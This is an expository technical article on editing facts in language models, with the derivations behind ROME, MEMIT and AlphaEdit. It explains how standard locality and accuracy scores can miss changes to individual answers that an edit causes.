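# Model editing and the gap between aggregate and local behaviour in neural networks

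## What model editing is and how edits are scored

Model editing means modifying a trained neural network so that its output changes on a chosen set of inputs and, ideally, nowhere else. Most research on it concerns language models. The typical edit replaces one fact the model reproduces with another, so many papers call the field knowledge editing.

A language model takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. They depend on the input and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 XL, an old model that editing researchers still use, has 1.5 billion weights, and Llama-3-8B has 8 billion. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The Space Needle is located in the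 city of", after which GPT reliably predicts "Seattle". For a longer answer, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The model has no entry for the Space Needle that someone could look up and overwrite. The weights that make the model likely to output "Seattle" also help produce other text, so it is hard to correct one fact without changing other outputs.

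### Why edit rather than retrain

Facts go out of date. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that a model trained in 2019 might still rate Theresa May as more likely than Boris Johnson to be the UK's prime minister. The thorough remedy is to retrain the model on corrected data, but Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) call the cost prohibitive in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on the new facts alone, costs less but leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses much of what it could reproduce before.

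According to Mitchell and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on a single correction also tends to overfit to that example, so it answers rephrasings of the question incorrectly and changes its answers to unrelated questions. Mixing the original training data back in better preserves the unrelated answers, but it requires the full training set, and in their experiments the model still did poorly on rephrasings. Editing methods try to avoid this damage while using few resources, as fine-tuning does.

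### One edit and five prompts

The running example comes from *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Before the edit, the model answers "Where does Watts Humphrey work?" with "the Illinois Institute of Technology". The edit should change this answer to "the Massachusetts Institute of Technology" (MIT). Five prompts show what a good edit has to achieve.

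| Kind of prompt | Prompt | Answer before | Answer wanted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | Where does Watts Humphrey work? | Illinois Institute of Technology | MIT |
| Rephrasing | Which institution employs Watts Humphrey? | Illinois Institute of Technology | MIT |
| Consequence | In which US state does Watts Humphrey work? | Illinois | Massachusetts |
| Neighbourhood prompt | Where does Mike, his colleague, work? | Illinois Institute of Technology | Illinois Institute of Technology |
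| Unrelated question | Who played Desmond Doss' father in *Hacksaw Ridge*? | Hugo Weaving | Hugo Weaving |

The edited prompt, the rephrasing and the consequence belong to the edit scope, the set of inputs whose answers should change. The other two prompts lie outside it. The answer about Mike is harder to preserve, because his prompt shares both its wording and its old answer with the edited prompt. An edit that changed the answer from Illinois to MIT for everyone would pass the first three tests and fail the one about Mike.

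### Three families of methods

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) sorts current methods into hyper-networks, locate-then-edit methods and external codebooks. The survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a coarser division between methods that change the original weights and methods that don't.

A hyper-network is a small helper network that computes the weight change. The best-known example is MEND, introduced by Mitchell and colleagues. MEND takes the gradient that fine-tuning would start from, which is the direction in weight space that raises the probability of "MIT" fastest, and transforms it into a better-targeted change. A single weight matrix in a large model can have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, so a network with whole matrices as input and output would be enormous. But for a single token, the gradient of such a matrix is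 the product of two vectors, so MEND only has to map these to two new vectors, whose product is the update. MEND is trained on practice edits. After each one, it is penalised if the new answer is unlikely on a rephrasing or if the next-token distribution has changed on an unrelated input. Once trained, it needs only the question about Humphrey and the new answer to make the edit.

Locate-then-edit methods need no trained helper. They compute a small change to a few weight matrices that stores the new answer. Meng and colleagues based one such method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on an experiment called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, once normally and once with random noise on the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state at a time.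 Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points. Further tests pointed to the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, each of which consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. ROME treats the second matrix as a store that maps keys to values, such as a vector representing "Watts Humphrey" to a vector carrying facts about him. To make "MIT" the new answer, ROME searches for a value vector that makes "MIT" likely while disturbing the model's continuation of "Watts Humphrey is a" as little as possible. It then changes the matrix so that Humphrey's key produces that vector.

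ROME edits one fact at a time. Hsueh and colleagues describe its successor, MEMIT, as editing many facts together by changing several consecutive middle layers. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should leave the layer's output unchanged for a sample of other knowledge, although Liu and colleagues note that this protection is only approximate.

External methods keep the original weights and add components beside them. SERAC stores edits in a memory and uses a classifier to determine whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second model answers using that edit; otherwise, the original model answers. Hsueh and colleagues describe GRACE as a wrapper around one chosen layer. It holds a codebook of internal representations of inputs that the model got wrong, along with learned replacements that lead to the desired outputs. WISE is a later external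 method. To handle the Humphrey edit, such methods must classify "Which institution employs Watts Humphrey?" as within the scope of the stored edit and the question about Mike as outside it.

A method can also combine these families. In MeG (Wan and colleagues), a generative network produces new weights for one extra neuron for each question, and sets them to zero when the question looks unrelated to any edit.

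### The standard scores

Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the original model gives to answer $y$ on input $x$, and $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability after the edit. An edit consists of a prompt $x_e$ and a new answer $y_e$. Edit success, which papers also call reliability or efficacy, is the share of edited prompts on which the new answer comes out on top:

$$\text{Edit success} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_e,\,y_e)}\; \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_y p_{\theta'}(y \mid x_e) = y_e\right]$$

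The bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 if not, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. Generalisation is the same average over the rephrasings $N(x_e)$:

$$\text{Generalisation} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \in N(x_e)}\; \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_y p_{\theta'}(y \mid x') = y_e\right]$$

Locality, or specificity, compares the two versions of the model on a set $U$ of inputs outside the edit scope:

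$$\text{Locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in U}\; \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_y p_{\theta'}(y \mid x) = \arg\max_y p_{\theta}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Each prompt for the Humphrey edit scores 0 or 1, and published scores are averages over hundreds or thousands of edits. The usual forms of the three formulas leave out the question about the US state, which tests a consequence of the edit, because generalisation tests have mostly used rephrasings.

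Papers define these terms differently. Mitchell and colleagues count rephrasings as part of edit success. The locality formula above follows Wan and colleagues, who count an answer as preserved if it is the same before and after the edit, whether or not it is correct. Hsueh and colleagues instead include only questions for which the original model's answer matched the recorded one. Benz and colleagues use "locality" to mean that the edit changes few parameters.

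Scores also depend on how the answer is obtained. Under teacher forcing, the scoring program supplies the correct earlier tokens and checks only whether the model ranks the next one first. In free generation, the model produces the whole answer itself, so an early mistake spoils the rest. Wan and colleagues report both measures for Llama-3 after 10,000 edits with MEMIT. Generalisation was 71.9 percent under teacher forcing and 50.9 percent in free generation, while edit success was 88.3 percent and 75.7 percent. Two papers can therefore report quite different numbers for equally good edits.

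### Measuring change below the top answer

A model can keep its top answer while the probabilities beneath it move. The usual measure of such movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they are the same. For an original distribution $P$ and an edited distribution $Q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

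Suppose that only two tokens can follow the question about Mike, "Illinois" and "Massachusetts". The original model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the edited model 0.6 and 0.4. Then

$$0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.2301 - 0.1386 = 0.0915$$

"Illinois" is still the top answer, so the locality formula shows no change. If the edit had moved the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the answer would have flipped and the divergence would have been about 0.335. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the first case gives about 0.105. Mitchell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both put the original model's distribution first.

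KL divergence has no upper limit and its size means little to most readers. Liu and colleagues therefore also use top-k overlap, the share of the k likeliest next tokens that the two versions have in common:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|S_k(x,\theta) \cap S_k(x,\theta')|}{k}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ most likely tokens. If four of the original top five tokens are still in the top five after the edit, the overlap is 0.8. Liu and colleagues take both measures at the last token of the question, before the answer starts. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on the wording of any particular answer, but it misses changes later in a long reply.

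Locality has to be judged together with edit success, because a method that leaves the model unchanged has perfect locality. When Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WISE changed the distributions on prompts outside the edit scope less than MEMIT did, with a mean KL divergence of 0.09 against 0.43. But only 18.0 percent of WISE's edits succeeded, compared with 97.4 percent of MEMIT's.

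### The two common datasets

The zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) dataset began as a collection of questions about entities, and researchers later adapted it for editing. Each record pairs a question with a rephrasing and an unrelated question. *MoEEdit* (2026) reproduces a record that also concerns Humphrey, but with a different fact. The question is "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?", the rephrasing is "What university did Watts Humphrey take part in?", and the unrelated question is the one about *Hacksaw Ridge*. The stilted rephrasing is typical of back-translation, in which software translates a sentence into another language and back. Mitchell and colleagues report that the zsRE rephrasings were produced this way. *PMET* (2023) explains that the edit replaces "Trinity College" with "University of Michigan", and that the model should then give the new answer to the question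 and its rephrasing without changing its answer to the unrelated question.

On zsRE, locality usually means accuracy on the unrelated question, judged against the dataset's answer rather than the original model's. Unedited GPT-2 XL gets 24.2 percent of these questions right in the 10,000 records that Meng and colleagues used. An edited model that kept all of the original model's answers, including the wrong ones, would therefore score 24.2 percent rather than 100. Meng and colleagues judged the score insensitive to damage.

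CounterFact is a dataset built to test model editing with harder cases. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, and the records typically include two rephrasings, ten neighbourhood prompts and three openings for free text. The model initially gives the false answers low probability, whereas earlier tests often used new answers that it already rated as likely. An edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one, on the edited prompt or on a rephrasing. A neighbourhood prompt counts as preserved if the old answer is still more probable than the new one. If an edit changes Mike's employer from MIT to the Illinois Institute of Technology, for example, it succeeds when the Illinois Institute of Technology is more probable than MIT, even if a third employer is more probable than both.

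Meng and colleagues combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0 on edited prompts, 96.4 on rephrasings and 75.4 on neighbourhood prompts, for a combined 89.2. The unedited model scored 78.1 on neighbourhood prompts, so the baseline for preservation is 78.1 rather than 100.

### Aggregate and local behaviour

All these scores are averages, and so are the benchmark results developers usually cite to describe a model. Aggregate behaviour is what a model does over many inputs, summed up in one number such as benchmark accuracy or perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better.

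$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Local behaviour is what the model does on one input or a small group of related inputs, such as the questions about Humphrey's employer. A model can have a good average and still do badly on particular inputs. MEMIT's score of 97.4 percent on 2,000 edits means that about 52 edits failed, and a reader can't tell which ones from the percentage.

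An edit can change answers that it should leave alone without changing the model's accuracy. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Pierre Curie's work in medicine, then tested it with a prompt about another physicist, Robert Millikan. The model had described Millikan as an astronomer before the edit, but after an edit with MEND it placed him in medicine. Both descriptions are wrong, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong would have shown no difference.

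An edit can also succeed on its own prompt but leave other answers unchanged that should have changed with it. After fine-tuning that limited how far each weight could move, the model still continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who" with the discovery of radium and radon. Across the CounterFact test on GPT-2 XL, this method made the new answer more probable than the old one on 99.1 percent of the edited prompts, but on only 48.7 percent of their rephrasings.

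## Why an average can stay steady while single answers change

For ROME and its successors, a short formula gives how much an edit changes the model's processing of each input, including inputs it was not meant to affect. Whether that change shows up in a test score depends on how the test combines its individual results. This is a matter of arithmetic, so it applies to any altered model.

### The smallest average disturbance

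ROME changes a matrix $W$ that turns a key $k$ into a value $v = Wk$. For a question about Watts Humphrey, the relevant key is at the last token of his name. The model processes text from left to right, so this key can depend on the name and the words before it, but not on the words after it. Meng and colleagues average the key over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, each followed by the name, so that the edit doesn't depend on one particular context.

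Now set all the keys that the layer has to handle side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the values they should produce as the columns of $V$. The derivation assumes that training has made $W$ the best possible fit between them, meaning that $W$ minimises $\|WK - V\|^2$, the sum of all squared errors. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

where $\top$ marks the transpose. The edit needs a new matrix $\hat W = W + \Delta$ that sends Humphrey's key $k_*$ exactly to the new value $v_*$ and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as it can:

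$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Because $W$ was already the best fit, the error of the new matrix splits neatly:

$$\|(W+\Delta)K - V\|^2 = \|WK - V\|^2 + \|\Delta K\|^2$$

The edit can't do anything about $\|WK - V\|^2$. What it minimises is therefore $\|\Delta K\|^2$, the squared change in the layer's output summed over all the old keys. Write $C = KK^\top$, which is the sum of $kk^\top$ over those keys. Lagrange multipliers, the textbook technique for minimising under a constraint, give $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top$ with a vector $\Lambda$ still to find. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$ isolates $\Delta$, and the requirement that $\Delta k_* = v_* - Wk_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

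$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Nobody has a list of all the keys that mattered in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

To see what happens to some other input, multiply its key $k$ by the new matrix and subtract the old output:

$$\hat W k - Wk = r(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad r(k) = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

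The edit shifts the layer's output for each key $k$ by $r(k)$ times the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$. The coefficient $r(k)$ is 1 for the edited key. If it is 0, the output doesn't change, and if it is negative, the output shifts in the opposite direction. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived the same coefficient in *Knowledge in Superposition* and interpreted it as the overlap between two keys after whitening, which rescales the sampled keys so that they spread equally in all directions.

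Two dimensions are enough for an example. Suppose that the sample consists of four keys $(1, 0)$ and one key $(0, 1)$, and that the edited key is $k_* = (1, 1)$. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 1.25$$

The common direction $(1, 0)$ receives $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$ of the change, and the rare direction $(0, 1)$ receives $1/1.25 = 0.8$. The two shares add up to 1 because $k_*$ is the sum of the two directions. An even split would cause a total squared disturbance of $4 \times 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$ over the five sampled keys. The ROME split causes $4 \times 0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.8$, the lowest total possible, but 0.64 of that falls on the one rare key.

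The term that protects old knowledge is an average over sampled text, so it protects common inputs most. This suggests, though the derivation does not show it, that a check on common inputs would make the edit look better than it is. The exposed inputs are those that are rare and also overlap with the edited key. A third direction with no part in $k_*$ would receive none of the edit, however rarely it appeared in the sample.

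*Moir* (2026) supports the inference with observations of models after many edits. General language performance held up under successive edits, but mathematics and coding performance collapsed to near zero much sooner. In the editors it covers, the update depends on the distribution of inputs only through $C$. *Moir* attributes the difference to the narrow text from which $C$ is computed, which leaves the directions needed for mathematics and code unconstrained. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related theorem about the model's internal representations. It shows that a disturbance of a given size causes more relative distortion in directions where the model's signal is normally weak. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the disturbance from a single edit often exceeded the normal signal in many directions. The theorem doesn't assume that these weak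 directions carry anything meaningful, so a large relative distortion need not change an answer.

### Why rephrasings and neighbours come together

The formula has no separate terms for inputs that should change and inputs that shouldn't. The question "Which institution employs Watts Humphrey?" gets the new answer only if its key overlaps with the edited key. If the key for his colleague Mike also overlaps, the edit pushes the answer about Mike toward the new one too.

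The share of the push needed to change an answer depends on how strongly the model favoured the old one. We measure this by the lead of "Illinois" over "MIT", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a positive lead means that "Illinois" is more probable. For simplicity, we assume that later layers pass the push on in proportion and that the full push lowers the lead by 6. The numbers below are invented.

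| Prompt | Share $r(k)$ | Lead before | Lead after a push of 6 | Lead after a push of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 1.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 |
| Rephrasing | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Question about Mike | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Question about another colleague | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

With a push of 6, the edit succeeds on its own prompt but fails on the rephrasing. It also changes Mike's employer, even though Mike's key overlaps less with the edited prompt's key than the rephrasing's key does. A stronger push makes the edit work on the rephrasing but also changes the other colleague's employer.

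In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) expressed this conflict as two bounds. The overlap $k^\top C^{-1}k_*$ must be above some minimum for every rephrasing and below some maximum for every unrelated input. Their proof also relies on a simplification, in which the edited layer reaches the output through a single attention layer, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. They note that the edit adds a new value on top of the old association without erasing it, so an input that receives only a small share of the new value still retrieves the old answer.

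Real keys violate both bounds. For 100 CounterFact examples on Llama-2, Yan and colleagues had another model write ten variants of each subject's name, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". The overlap, which is 1.0 for the original name, generally fell below 0.4 and sometimes dropped to the level of random keys. With 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt, the overlap ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Yan and colleagues then searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages with keys close to the edited ones. For Michael Jordan, the closest was a passage ending "reach 10,000 career assists. Kobe". This match shows that two basketball players are close together in the space where ROME makes its edit, although the search scores can't be read as shares of the change because they aren't divided by the edited key's own score.

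Yan and colleagues also tested the explanation by training a small adapter to move the keys of alternative names towards the edited key. ROME's success rose from 61.0 to 88.0 percent on names the adapter had seen in training, and from 62.6 to 75.5 percent on new names. As the formula predicts, the edit applied to alternative names more often once their keys were closer to the edited key. Other answers were slightly affected, with locality dropping from 96.1 to 94.6.

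An edit placed in a later layer also depends more on the prompt's wording, because the network has had more opportunity by then to mix the subject's name with its context. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared the subject's keys in original and rephrased prompts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

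No choice of $C$ can protect other facts about Humphrey. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) explains that these methods derive the key from the subject and the value from the answer. The question about Humphrey's university therefore has nearly the same key as the question about his employer, and its share is close to 1. The model still answers the university question correctly only if the new value $v_*$ happens to preserve that fact, and the search for $v_*$ checks only the continuation of "Watts Humphrey is a". If a user edits the employer and the university in one batch, the method has to map one key to two values. *MEMIT-Merge* found that such collisions considerably weaken MEMIT.

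### How much keys overlap

Hu and colleagues calculated $r$ for all pairs among 128 subjects from CounterFact, in the layers of eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most values were very close to zero, but the distributions had heavy tails. A few pairs overlapped strongly, so the typical pair is a poor guide to the worst one. In the first layer of three GPT-2 models and GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a value above 0.95. According to Hu and colleagues, an edit in that layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French therefore does the same for Bukovsky. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" reached 1.00 in GPT-J.

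The names in each pair also end in the same characters. The first layer has barely combined the last token of a name with the earlier tokens, so shared spelling may explain part of the overlap. ROME and MEMIT normally edit later layers, where other pairs overlap.

Within a family, larger models had values more tightly concentrated around zero. If the trend continues, an edit to a much larger model would have less effect on the typical unrelated input. But the largest model in that comparison had only 13 billion weights, and strong overlaps can still occur in the tail of a tighter distribution.

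Over a series of edits, the disturbances add up. If $\delta_i$ is the change in value that edit $i$ makes at its own key, the output for an old key $k$ moves by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(k)\,\delta_i$$

where $r_i(k)$ is the key's share in edit $i$. Positive and negative shares can offset each other, but a key that overlaps with many edits in the same way drifts steadily. Earlier edits are exposed too, because every later edit adds its own disturbance to their keys. The first of 2,000 edits has to survive the other 1,999.

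*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues that $C$ is unnecessary. The keys of different subjects are, it argues, already almost at right angles, so the identity matrix could replace $C$ without harming unrelated knowledge. It also argues that $C^{-1}$ magnifies small differences in wording. This effect appears in the two-dimensional example. If a rephrasing moves the key from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0.8)$, its share drops to 0.84 with $C$ but only to 0.90 with the identity. If the key moves to $(0.8, 1)$ instead, its share is 0.96 with $C$ and again 0.90 with the identity. Dividing by $C$ thus makes the edit more sensitive to variation along rare directions and less sensitive along common ones.

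Hu and colleagues, by contrast, measured angles in the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that most pairs of keys were near right angles after whitening, with no such tendency in the raw keys. The two findings may hold for different layers. If raw keys are nearly at right angles in the layers that editors use, dropping $C$ would help rephrasings without harming neighbours. If they aren't, dropping it would let edits disturb common inputs that $C$ now protects.

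### MEMIT's weighted compromise

ROME's condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$ is absolute. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains why this doesn't extend to thousands of facts: that many exact conditions would probably contradict each other or severely damage the model. MEMIT instead treats old and new associations as competing demands. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) the new matrix minimises

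$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\hat W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\|\hat W k_i - v_i\|^2$$

where the first $n$ pairs are old and the remaining $u$ are new. Put the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and the changes in value that they require into a matrix $R$. The solution is

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$ is an average over sampled inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. A typical value of $\lambda$ is 15,000.

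For a single edit, the formula reduces to ROME's shares multiplied by one common factor:

$$\frac{a}{1+a}\;r(k), \qquad a = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$$

With $C_0$ equal to the example's $C$, $a$ is 1.25 and the factor is 0.56, so the edited key gets 0.56 of the requested change. The rare direction gets 0.44 and the common direction 0.11. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers these shares to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.08, but the rare direction still moves four times as far as the common one. A higher $\lambda$ therefore weakens a single edit everywhere but does not shift it away from the inputs it affects most.

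Meng and colleagues spread the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). They first compute the internal state that the last of these layers should produce at the end of the subject's name. They then update the first layer to cover a sixth of the distance to that state, the next to cover a fifth of what remains, and so on, with the last layer updated to cover the rest. They run the model again after each update because changing one layer alters the keys of the next. Each layer has its own $C_0$ and its own overlaps, so each update can slightly disturb how the model processes an unrelated input.

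### AlphaEdit's projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, set out to remove the compromise. If an update leaves the layer's output unchanged for every key that needs protection, the edit can concentrate on the new facts. The keys to protect form a matrix $K_0$, in practice computed from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. The method breaks $K_0K_0^\top$ down into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the sampled keys use it. It then builds a projection $P$ that keeps only the unused directions, the null space. Since $PK_0 = 0$, it follows that

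$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the sampled keys produce exactly the values they produced before.

The equation holds only if the directions are unused, with eigenvalues of zero. *EvoEdit* (2025) notes that this is rare in practice, so the method needs a threshold. Fang and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 as unused. The edit still affects sampled inputs that have a small component along such a direction.

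Extend the example by a third direction that the sample hardly uses, so that $K_0K_0^\top$ has the eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.005, and let the edited key be $(1, 1, 0.5)$. AlphaEdit blocks the first two directions. Its formula also contains a term that keeps the update small, and for one edit the share of a key becomes

$$\frac{k^\top Pk_*}{1 + k_*^\top Pk_*}$$

The keys $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ receive none of the requested change. The edited key receives only $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$ of it, because most of that key lies in blocked directions. The key $(0, 0, 1)$ receives $0.5/1.25 = 0.4$, twice as much as the edited key. Yet the squared disturbance summed over the sample is only $0.4^2 \times 0.005 = 0.0008$, so a check on the sample would find practically no damage.

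Real keys have thousands of dimensions and usually leave more room for edits. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, Fang and colleagues measured an edit success of 98.9 percent, but the score on neighbourhood prompts fell from 89.5 to 67.9. Protecting the sampled keys therefore did not protect every neighbour.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) adds that the null space has a limited number of dimensions and that AlphaEdit computes it once, from a fixed sample. Knowledge missing from that sample is not guaranteed to be preserved. It is also uncertain how much of AlphaEdit's success in preserving answers comes from the projection. *FisherEdit* (2026) considers two other possible reasons for that success, the strength of the term that keeps the update small and the choice of threshold.

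### Changes that cancel

So far the question has been which inputs an edit disturbs. The rest concerns what a score reveals about the disturbance. Suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and that 60 answers go from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right between two versions of a model. Accuracy is the same to the last digit, but 120 questions, or 12 percent, have flipped. In general, with $L$ losses and $G$ gains among $N$ items,

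$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{G - L}{N}, \qquad \text{share of flips} = \frac{G + L}{N}$$

Unchanged accuracy means only that gains equal losses ($G = L$). If the model gets 700 of the 1,000 questions right both before and after the edit, the number of flips can range from 0 to 600, because at most 300 wrong answers can become right and an equal number of right answers must become wrong.

Gains and losses can nearly cancel out even though a good model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a wrong answer can also change to another wrong option. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) attributes the near-balance to the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best option. The paper studies compression, mostly quantisation, which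 stores a model's weights at lower precision and so disturbs all its probabilities slightly. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, the average margin was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. A small disturbance overturns narrow margins first, so one 4-bit compression changed 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

As a rough check, these percentages imply that a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right would lose 30 right answers and change about 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 became correct, the model would gain 18 right answers. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, although 4.8 percent of the questions had switched between right and wrong. Gains would equal losses if 57 percent of the changed wrong answers became correct. Dutta and colleagues point out that the odds are better than a third, because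 the remaining options aren't equally likely. The margins explain why losses and gains are similar in size, but the two don't have to be equal.

Gains and losses probably cancel out less often after a single edit than after compression, because ROME pushes all affected inputs in the same direction, towards "MIT" in the running example. The edit can correct a wrong answer only where this push happens to produce the right one. Thousands of edits with unrelated answers push in many directions, and their combined effect may be more like noise.

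### Changes that a test misses

A single edit can leave a benchmark score alone for a simpler reason, which is that the benchmark contains no affected question. If an edit affects a fraction $f$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ randomly drawn test questions miss all of them is

$$(1 - f)^n$$

If a fraction $f = 1/10{,}000$ of questions is affected, a test of $n = 1{,}000$ random questions has about a 90 percent chance of including none of them. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, a tester needs about $3/f$ questions, here 30,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. At the same rate, a service that answers ten million questions a day would give about 1,000 affected answers.

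Even if a test included a question whose answer the edit changed, the score would hardly move. If an edit affected one answer in 10,000 and every affected answer went from right to wrong, the expected loss of accuracy would be 0.01 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions with an accuracy of 70 percent, the random choice of questions alone produces a standard error of about 1.4 points.

The formula also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the inputs that define $f$. Benchmarks seldom match real use that closely, and they may contain none of the affected inputs. A tester who knows where to look can choose questions that are more likely to be affected. For example, the Humphrey edit might affect one in ten questions about the employers of computer scientists. A set of thirty such questions would then have a 96 percent chance of including at least one affected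 question.

A hit counts only if the scoring detects the changed answer. If it does so for a fraction $q$ of the affected inputs, $fq$ replaces $f$. With $q = 0.2$, the 30,000 questions become 150,000.

### Scores that are too coarse

Several common scoring rules make $q$ small. Right-or-wrong scoring does not count changes from one wrong answer to another, such as the change in Millikan's field from astronomy to medicine. Dutta and colleagues also leave such changes out of their flip count, and calculate that including them would raise the count on MMLU by 43 percent.

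CounterFact's comparison of two candidates is coarser still. Liu and colleagues criticise it for detecting little except a move to the one new answer it checks. Suppose the model gives Mike's employer as Illinois with probability 0.5, MIT with 0.1 and Stanford with 0.4. After an edit, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.65. The model now favours Stanford, but the test counts the old answer as preserved because Illinois is still more probable than MIT. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.22. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to a different kind of compression, in which the test reduces a whole distribution to a single expected answer and so leaves no distributions to compare.

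Edits by fine-tuning have the same blind spot in their training objective. Cross-entropy, the usual objective, rewards a high probability for the new answer $y$. Written in terms of logits, the raw scores $z$ from which a model computes its probabilities, it is

$$-\ln p(y) = -z_y + \ln\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) observe in *KLOD* that training can lower the cross-entropy by raising the score of $y$ or by lowering the scores of other tokens. For example, the original model might give MIT a probability of 0.1, Illinois 0.6 and Stanford 0.3, and training might raise MIT to 0.8. Illinois and Stanford could then receive 0.13 and 0.07, roughly their old proportion, or 0.02 and 0.18, which reverses their order. Both outcomes have a cross-entropy of 0.22 and count as a successful edit, and the objective does not favour the one that preserves the order. Jeong and colleagues argue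 that such rearrangements accumulate over many edits and erode locality.

### Why perplexity can stay the same

Perplexity can reflect smaller changes than accuracy because it uses the probabilities themselves, but it averages their logarithms, so increases and decreases can still offset each other. If a model gives two successive tokens of a text a probability of 0.25 each, its perplexity on them is 4. If an altered model gives them 0.5 and 0.125, the product is the same, so the perplexity is still 4.

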